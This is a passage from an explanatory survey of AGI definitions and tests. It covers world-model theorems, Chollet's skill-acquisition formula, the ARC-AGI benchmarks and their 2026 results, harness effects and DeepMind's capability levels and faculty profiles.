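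The proof assumes that the agent knows which intervention has occurred and that its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine whether the decision was right. It also assumes that some changes to the environment would change the best decision. Richens and Everitt show that in almost every environment of this kind, the agent's best decisions under all these interventions and random mixtures of them determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect its success. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the outcome varies but not its average.

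The proof looks for the point at which the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat patients for an infection without being able to test for it. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An observer wants to find out what the doctor's decisions imply about $p$, the probability of infection among patients who have received a preventive drug. In ward A, the hospital has given everyone the drug. In ward B, everyone is infected. The observer tells the doctor that a patient comes from ward A with probability $q$, and otherwise from ward B. The doctor is indifferent when not treating is as likely to be right as treating:

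$$q(1-p) = qp + (1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{2q}.$$

If the doctor starts treating patients when $q$ falls below 0.625, then $p$ is 0.2. The observer can repeat this with a ward where nobody has received the drug. If the result is 0.4, the doctor's decisions also imply that the drug halves the risk.

If a doctor's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the model an observer recovers from them is slightly inaccurate and may leave out weak causes. Richens and Everitt measured this effect in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and found that the recovered models became more accurate as the agent's decisions improved. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after these interventions.

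The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, which few real systems could do. It also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment. This excludes most control problems, such as steering a robot, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* covers agents whose actions change the environment. It keeps the rules of the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe, and the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes environments with irreversible changes, such as a vase breaking for good.

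A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance (90% of it if $\delta = 0.1$).

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* lists generative video models and learned simulators among the things that people call world models. The theorem uses the term more narrowly, for a set of estimated probabilities. If $p$ is now the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, an observer can estimate it from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

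$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for $n = 101$ and 0.007 for $n = 10{,}001$. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For $n = 10{,}001$, the error is at most about 0.02.

The observer estimates each probability by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door opens with some fixed probability each time a robot pushes it. Before pushing the door ten times, the robot presses a left button to aim for at most $r$ openings or a right button to aim for more than $r$. It should choose whichever result is more likely. If it presses the right button for every $r$ up to 6 and the left button from 7 onward, its choices imply that the median number of openings is seven, so the probability is about 0.7. More pushes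 give a more precise estimate. The observer needs only the robot's choices, so the method works regardless of the robot's internal design.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. To get through a door on the next push, a robot needs to know which of two doors is more likely to open, but not how likely either is. The paper proves that if an agent is optimal only for such goals, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities. An agent can also do well without knowing much about rare events, since they seldom affect whether it succeeds.

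Pursuing many goals also requires less knowledge than adapting to many changes in the environment. Suppose two lamps always light up at the same time. To plan well, an agent needs to know whether one lamp switches on the other only if someone might interfere with them, for example by removing one. So a criterion that changes the environment can provide evidence of causal knowledge that a criterion with many goals in one environment can't.

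Real agents rarely meet the theorem's condition, because they usually fail completely at some goals. The paper therefore tests agents in a randomly generated environment of 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. Their policies still yielded models with low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

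This result is compatible with part of Brooks's position, since a robot without an explicit map or simulator can satisfy the theorem. But it implies that training an agent to achieve long goals in a domain is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that domain, so designers can't avoid this difficulty by leaving out an explicit model.

### Chance, hidden information and memory

Two papers from 2026 extend the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) requires an agent that sometimes acts at random to achieve more than half the best possible success rate. An agent that chose between the robot's two buttons by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half that rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

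The extension to hidden information applies even to an agent that can't observe anything. The goals concern the true state of the world, so a blind agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After its initial bet, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, so only the bet requires knowledge. An agent that always bets correctly must have the true probabilities built into its policy. Cifuentes points out that the theorem fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead, and might fail if slow success counted for less. Whether a competent agent must have a model therefore depends partly on which goals count as part of competence.

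*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that agents do well on average, and proves that they also need memory. Suppose someone puts keys in one of two identical drawers, and an agent that watched has to bet on whether they are in the left one. Depending on what the agent saw, the probability that they are is 0.9 or 0.1. If its memory is the same in both cases, its bets will be right half the time on average, whereas they could be right 90% of the time if it remembered what it saw. An agent that does well on many questions like this must therefore remember the differences that matter for them.

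Even if an agent makes every bet correctly, its bets don't reveal exactly how likely it thinks each event is. An agent that bets on an event might consider it 60% or 90% likely. An observer can narrow this down by offering lotteries with known odds as an alternative. If the agent prefers betting on the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, its estimate lies between 70% and 80%.

Even exact probabilities don't settle what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. An agent could predict both recovery rates perfectly without knowing which of these is true.

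The most important limit for a criterion of AGI is that doing well on a test guarantees knowledge only of the distinctions it tests. An agent that does well at a thousand kitchen tasks must have a model of the parts of a kitchen that affect the results, but it may know nothing about the sea. Nayebi also shows that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests, and remember no more than the tests require, must draw the same distinctions, though they may label them differently internally. These theorems can show that a system has a model, but someone still has to choose tasks broad enough to require a model of the world in general.

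### Experiments on trained systems

Researchers can also look for a world model inside a system. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal activity represented the state of the board. When the researchers changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data.

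Being able to change the predictions this way is stronger evidence than being able to read the board from the model's activity. Researchers usually train a separate program to do the reading, and *General agents contain world models* warns that it can then be unclear whether the knowledge is in the system, the reading program or both. But looking inside has an advantage over the method with bets, because it may find knowledge that a system fails to use. For example, a robot might have an accurate map and still plan its routes badly.

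Another approach is to let a system explore an unfamiliar world and then test what it has learned. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, call their version WorldTest. The system first explores a world without any rewards and can reset it at any time. It is told what type of task will follow but not the details. It chooses when to stop exploring and then enters a modified version of the world, where the test scores only its behavior.

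AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small worlds on grids from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129. The examinee has to fill in hidden parts of an image, report when the world's rules change, and plan a series of actions that produces a given arrangement. Warrier and colleagues compare these tasks to what people can do in a familiar kitchen, such as judging when food in a covered pot will be ready, noticing that the knives are in a different drawer, and planning the steps of a recipe.

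A system can't pass by repeating actions that earned rewards during exploration, because exploration offers no rewards. Detecting new rules also resembles the swap between two warehouses in the previous section, since the system must compare the world it has learned with a different one. But it only has to report the change, not show that its knowledge improves its actions.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five leading AI models. People did substantially better, which the researchers attribute to differences in how people and models explored and updated their beliefs. The result is therefore evidence that these models were worse at learning about new worlds, but not that they would have been unable to use such knowledge if they had it. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and AI has improved so quickly since then that the gap is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

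### Defining AGI by internals or by capabilities

The theorems help people who want to define AGI by what it can do. Those people can agree that a general intelligence needs a model of the world and reply that sufficiently broad success guarantees one. Success is also easier to measure than the presence of a model. Most of what people hope or fear from AGI depends on what it does, so if a machine could do everything people can, it would be odd to withhold the name just because the machine worked in an unexpected way.

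The best argument for looking at a system's internals is that nobody can test it on everything. An approximation can be excellent in the range where someone checks it and terrible elsewhere. For example, the polynomial $x - x^3/6$ differs from $\sin x$ by less than 0.0003 at $x = 0.5$, but at $x = 5$ the sine is about −0.96 and the polynomial about −15.8. A machine might similarly match people on every task its examiners thought of and fail on others. Someone who understood how the machine worked could predict failures that its scores alone would not reveal.

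Harder tests may not remove this problem. Suppose developers train a machine only on what people knew up to some year and then ask it to make later discoveries. It may manage those made within a few months by combining known ideas from distant fields, which is easier for a machine trained on many fields than for a human specialist. If the test instead required discoveries made 80 years later, nearly all people would fail it.

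But the comparison with the sine function assumes that general intelligence has an exact form that other systems only approximate. If many mechanisms can produce it, to different degrees, there may be no single set of internals to look for. People who want an internal criterion have to say which internals matter, and so far they agree less on this than on which abilities a general intelligence should have.

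Suppose the giant lookup table copies an agent that meets the competence condition in *General agents contain world models*. If an observer offers it the bets about the door, its stored choices will reveal the same probability of 0.7, so the table contains a world model in the theorem's sense. According to the paper, the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Kenton and colleagues' test, if it considers only behavior, wouldn't exclude the table either, because a complete table has entries for what to do after finding out that the cheese has moved. The table would therefore meet an internal criterion that requires only this kind of model or only this kind of adaptation.

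Changing the system's internals, as in the Othello experiment, would distinguish the table from a system that uses a model. Suppose the door starts to stick, so that it opens only 20% of the time. If a system stores this probability in one place and uses it for planning, changing that number from 0.7 to 0.2 would correct every decision that depends on it. In the table, someone would have to find and rewrite every affected entry. An internal criterion could therefore require a model that the system uses, so that a single change to it has the right effects across many tasks. This would exclude the table, but examiners would need access to the system's internals and enough understanding of them to know what to change.

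Defenders of a behavioral criterion can answer that no real machine could work like the full table. A machine that handles a wide variety of unfamiliar tasks doesn't have room to store a separate answer for every possible situation, so it has to reuse stored information across situations. If it had only memorized answers, it would fail when an examiner asked new questions.

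## Controlled tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks

A simple way to test whether a machine has only memorized answers is to give it problems nobody has set before. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this idea, and three generations of tests have followed. In September 2026 a model scored almost every point on the newest test, but the organization that runs the test declined to call the model an AGI.

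### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers can buy a good score. ARC Prize, the foundation he and Mike Knoop set up to run these tests, explains that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge gives a system skill while hiding how well it generalizes. For example, a company that wants a program to win at a new card game can pay experts to write their strategy into it, or let it play a billion games. Either might work, but if the game's publisher changes two rules, the company may have to pay for the same work again. A person who learned the original game in an afternoon would probably adjust in ten minutes.

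Chollet therefore proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses.

### The formula

Like universal intelligence, Chollet's formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Let $S$ be the shortest program that performs a task at the required level, $H(S)$ its length in bits, and $H(S \mid x)$ the number of bits still missing for someone who already has $x$. In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks is

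$$I = \operatorname*{avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} q_C\,\frac{G}{P+E}\right].$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the skill required on task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is a weight for how valuable that skill is. The sum runs over every curriculum $C$ (a sequence of training situations) that brings the system to the required level. Each curriculum has probability $q_C$, so a system can't get a high score from one lucky curriculum.

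The numerator $G$ is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the training nor the system's initial knowledge supplies:

$$G = \frac{H(S \mid R, A_0)}{H(S)}.$$

$R$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and $A_0$ is the system before training. If the exam only repeats the training situations, $R$ already solves it and $G$ is zero.

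$P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has from the start:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}.$$

$E$ is experience, the useful information that the system receives during training, again as a fraction of $H(S)$. Information counts only if the system lacks it at that moment. A clue that the system forgets and sees again counts twice, so $E$ can exceed 1.

For example, suppose two robots, A and B, are learning to open a puzzle box, and the shortest solution is 100 bits long. Both start with 20 of those bits, so $P = 0.2$. Given what they know at the start and the shortest program that fits the training, 50 bits of the solution are still missing, so $G = 0.5$. Each demonstration provides 10 useful bits. Robot A masters the box after eight demonstrations, which gives it an $E$ of 0.8. Robot B keeps forgetting, so its trainer has to repeat the same eight demonstrations,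 for 23 showings in all. A third robot, C, leaves the factory with the complete solution.

| Robot | $G$ | $P$ | $E$ | $G/(P+E)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three open the box equally well. A scores two and a half times as high as B because it needed less experience, and C scores zero because it had nothing left to work out.

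*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. For example, an old mathematician who learns slowly but proves deep theorems with what she already knows would score low on Chollet's formula, though most people would consider her very intelligent.

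The formula provides a measure but no threshold. ARC Prize adds a threshold by comparing machines with people. The foundation's paper on its newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition specifies both the breadth of skills and the level of efficiency required.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Nobody can compute the terms of Chollet's formula, so he designed his tests to control them. The tasks require only "core knowledge", such as object persistence and basic geometry, and every test-taker gets the same few examples.

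The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A rule might be to fill every closed loop with yellow. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step and had trained on the public ARC tasks, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

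ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept its predecessor's format but required longer chains of reasoning. People needed about 300 seconds per task, up from 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per task.

Both tests kept their scoring tasks secret, but developers could still train a model to do well on them. A lab can have a model generate similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this happened with both tests, deliberately or not. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning during a test, although nobody had told it which color the number 3 stood for. If the conclusion is right, the models had far more relevant experience than the few examples given in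 each task.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses small video games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors and, depending on the game, can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Models are told in the prompt to win the game, but not what the rules are or what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

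The designers banned letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also used a kind of compression test for novelty. Two games were probably too similar if a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Random play had to fail at every level after the tutorial, even over a million steps. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept private another 110, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Half of the private games, the "semi-private" set, are for testing commercial models, and the other half are for the contest.

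To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on the first attempt. This is what ARC Prize means when it writes that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

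The score measures action efficiency. If $a$ is the number of actions the AI took to complete a level, and $h$ is the median among people who completed it, the level score is

$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from distorting the total. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

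$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25 + 0}{15} \approx 47\%.$$

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15. The final result is the average score across all games.

Only actions in the game count, so a model loses no points for thinking longer. The number of actions roughly corresponds to $E$, the experience term in Chollet's formula, but it covers only experience gained in the game itself. A language model was also trained on much of the internet, and a human tester may have played video games for twenty years. The designers tried to make such prior experience useless by keeping the games unfamiliar, a precaution that ARC-AGI-1 and 2 also relied on and that eventually failed for them.

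### From below 1% to 99.9%

At launch, the best score among leading models was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by the models that came next, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. Scores rose much more over the rest of the year. The table gives scores on private games, taken from ARC Prize, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

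| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapter run with maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't get its score by trying everything. Once the leading models understood how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

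Astra is much less efficient than humans in money and energy. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra therefore performs "as efficiently as a human" when measured by actions, but not by money or energy, and the definition doesn't specify which measure matters. Chollet's formula counts only information, so it would support ARC Prize's choice of actions.

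The annual contest, whose results ARC Prize announced on December 4, has stricter limits, requiring programs to run offline on modest hardware. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from 24% the year before, and that three other teams also passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the grand prize for that track remains unclaimed. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Hardly anyone would consider such a small model generally intelligent, which is a reason to interpret these scores cautiously.

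### What the two harnesses test

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. When a test of general intelligence ranks such a model far below an ordinary person, the model may have a real weakness or the test may be flawed. In this case, much of the low score was due to the harness.

The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once this record reached 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

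ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The provider's adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it, which for Astra are the same two that helped Sol. These features matter more than the amount of reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Constantin also criticizes the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

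The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with one another because it is the same for all of them, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human testers kept their memories from one key press to the next. Under the standard conditions, they would have had to forget their thoughts after each move and rely on a notepad. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Perhaps it should, but the definition doesn't require this unless people can do it too.

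A harness can also contain the solution. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer but rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". Results with a harness from Duke University are good evidence for this distinction, because its designers' ideas helped with some games and not with others. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness.

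*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. The harness raised existing Claude models to 99% on the public games without changing their weights. But people devised this method, so they deserve part of the credit for the score. The researchers also used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, whereas human testers got one attempt.

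ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could build its own tools by writing and executing code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and then modeled the guards' patrols. Nobody else had worked out the game for it. ARC Prize notes that the comparison with people is still uneven because the human testers had no computer to program.

### The reference cases

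Neither a thermostat nor a chess engine can play these games. Chollet's formula would give the chess engine a low score even for chess, because its skill comes mostly from built-in knowledge or a huge amount of practice.

The giant lookup table, which already contains every solution, scores zero under the formula for skill-acquisition efficiency because, like Robot C, it has nothing left to generalize. This makes the formula stricter than universal intelligence, which ranks the table equal to the agent it copies. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so a table that copied Astra would score 99.9%. ARC Prize released a small table of this kind, a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, to show why scores on those games don't count.

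*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a language model with fixed weights and no training on the test games. The system learned each game only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. A system can therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-3 with temporary learning. It is less clear whether temporary learning meets the definition, because someone who mastered a game and forgot it a few hours later wouldn't normally count as having acquired a skill. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether learning lasts, since it never has a player return to an old game the next day.

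People qualify as a group because ARC Prize included only games that some of them had solved, but the average individual doesn't reach 100%. That score means matching the median player among those who completed each level, not counting those who gave up. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for a typical person is about right, Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness was already better, even though its games were harder.

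### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress" but, unlike OpenAI's president, doesn't claim that AGI has arrived. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games, unlike the real world, are small and deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals.

Determinism makes learning much easier. If a button opens a door once in a deterministic game, it will open it again in the same situation. If a button works only some of the time and has opened the door on seven of ten tries, the player still can't be sure that it works more than half the time, because a button that works exactly half the time would do at least that well in 17% of such trials. Doctors and farmers face this problem constantly, but a player can get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without dealing with it.

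Another limitation is that the games have fixed goals. The paper on ARC-AGI-3 includes goal-setting among the abilities that the games test, but the designers have already chosen what counts as winning, and the player only has to discover it. The games therefore don't test whether a player can choose a worthwhile goal, as a scientist must when deciding which question to spend the next five years on.

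Both limitations show that the test is narrower than the definition, not that Astra fails to meet it. Astra might also be good at learning from noisy evidence. Success in other areas is some evidence that these abilities carry over. Faisal reports that ARC Prize connected the year's AI proofs in mathematics, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, with the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration. Such proofs are far harder than a grid game, but people chose the problems and stated them precisely, so the proofs don't show that a machine can choose its own goals.

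### A new benchmark after each success

ARC Prize has moved to a harder test twice, and it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Its definition of AGI has stayed the same, but it says openly that its target changes because the tests measure the remaining gap between current AI and human-level AGI.

The definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, so a system doesn't meet it if it fails to learn a simple game that ordinary people learn in ten minutes under comparable conditions. If the system succeeds, it has passed on one kind of skill out of a vast number, and it makes sense to look for another that it might fail to learn. The tests therefore work as a search for counterexamples, like the comparison with scientists that Bennett's definition calls for, and it is reasonable to replace a test that no longer finds any.

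No test in the series can show that a system *is* an AGI. In 2024, Chollet suggested a stopping point for the search: AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule is usable, but it depends on how hard and how cleverly people look for such tasks. Several years of well-funded failure to find any would be strong evidence of AGI.

Chollet's rule also limits what a new benchmark may contain. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will address the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, and ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate AI systems that improve themselves. Most people have never made an important invention, and no one has redesigned their own brain. If untrained people can do the new tasks in an afternoon at a test center, ARC-AGI-4 will continue the same search. If most of them can't, the standard will have changed,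 and a low score won't show that a machine falls short of ordinary human learning.

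## Comparison with human abilities: levels and test batteries

ARC-AGI-3 can show that a system is bad at learning unfamiliar games, but it covers only one kind of skill. Capability-based definitions of AGI are meant to be broader. They list the abilities that make up general intelligence and compare a system with people on each one. The same system can score very differently depending on which abilities and people a definition includes and how it combines the results.

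### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI doesn't need to be conscious or think like a person. It should require both breadth and good performance. It should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should not require that a system be deployed, because laws or public opinion can keep a capable system out of use. The tasks should resemble things people value, even if those are harder to score. Finally, the definition should include stages of progress as well as an endpoint.

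The resulting grid has two columns, for narrow and general systems, and six levels of performance. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | | Calculator | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
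| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT was Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, so it counted as an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the closest match to most earlier ideas of AGI, which makes it the natural threshold for AGI.

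That threshold is higher than it sounds, because the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Finnish, for example, has to match the typical person who can translate Finnish. Hardly anyone could reach that level on most cognitive tasks, since nobody has learned most of the skills that other people have.

The grid also leaves open which tasks count and how many of them a system must master. A system that reaches the median of skilled adults on 85 of 100 tasks is a Competent AGI if the required share is 80%, but not if it is 90%. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, and decline to name a figure. They also want testers to keep adding tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that nobody has fixed a procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks, so the people in charge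 could change them just when a decision depends on them.

Another weakness of the grid is that it has only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized it for treating generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they grade generality as well as performance.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

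In March 2026, DeepMind researchers returned to the question of which tasks count toward AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

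Examiners would first give a system many private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. Examiners would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would give the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues also want examiners to measure response speed, but do not count it among the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

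A profile avoids the problem of averaging, but it still leaves open which profiles count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues discuss two possible criteria, scoring above the median in all ten faculties and reaching the 99th percentile in all ten. They write that a system meeting the first criterion matches the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but the system may not match half the people in all ten faculties at once. If Ann has an excellent memory but reasons poorly, and Bob reasons very well but has a poor memory, a system slightly above the median in both faculties falls short of Ann in memory and of Bob in reasoning.

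If human scores in ten faculties follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, a system at the median in every faculty would match or outperform only one person in eleven in all ten. Only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten, so this threshold would exclude most of the people whose scores were used to set it. The 99th percentile is a much safer threshold. At most 1% of people would beat a system at that level in any given faculty, so at most 10% would beat it in at least one of the ten, and it would match or outperform at least 90% of the sample in all ten.

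Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method only with imaginary systems. They found too few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so Google opened a public competition to create some. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the competition in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

### Minimal AGI

Shane Legg, a co-author of both DeepMind papers, uses a simpler threshold. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a scale that runs from minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, to full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies. Artificial superintelligence comes after full AGI.

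Legg's test has two stages. A system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for weak points, and it qualifies as an AGI if they find none. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg accepted that some undiscovered weakness might remain, but argued that a system is an AGI "for all practical purposes" if people can't find one with some effort.

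Legg's test is close to Chollet's rule that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Legg adds a time limit, so that the search for such tasks can end, and access to the system's internals, which makes the search more thorough. For example, someone who knows how a system stores information can guess what it will lose.

### One success and consistent success

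A search of this kind needs a rule for when a system has failed. If a model counts the mugs in a photograph correctly five times out of six, it's unclear whether it can count mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every family started from a question that at least one of five leading models got wrong in mid-2026 and at least three of four people answered correctly.

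Each model answered every question six times. If it was right $c$ times, the probability that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

A model that is right on a question five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, and any four of its six answers include at least one correct one. But the probability that all four are correct is 5/15, or 33%. For the strictest score, Kelly and colleagues multiply the all-correct probabilities for the four questions in a family, so a model has to be right 16 times in a row.

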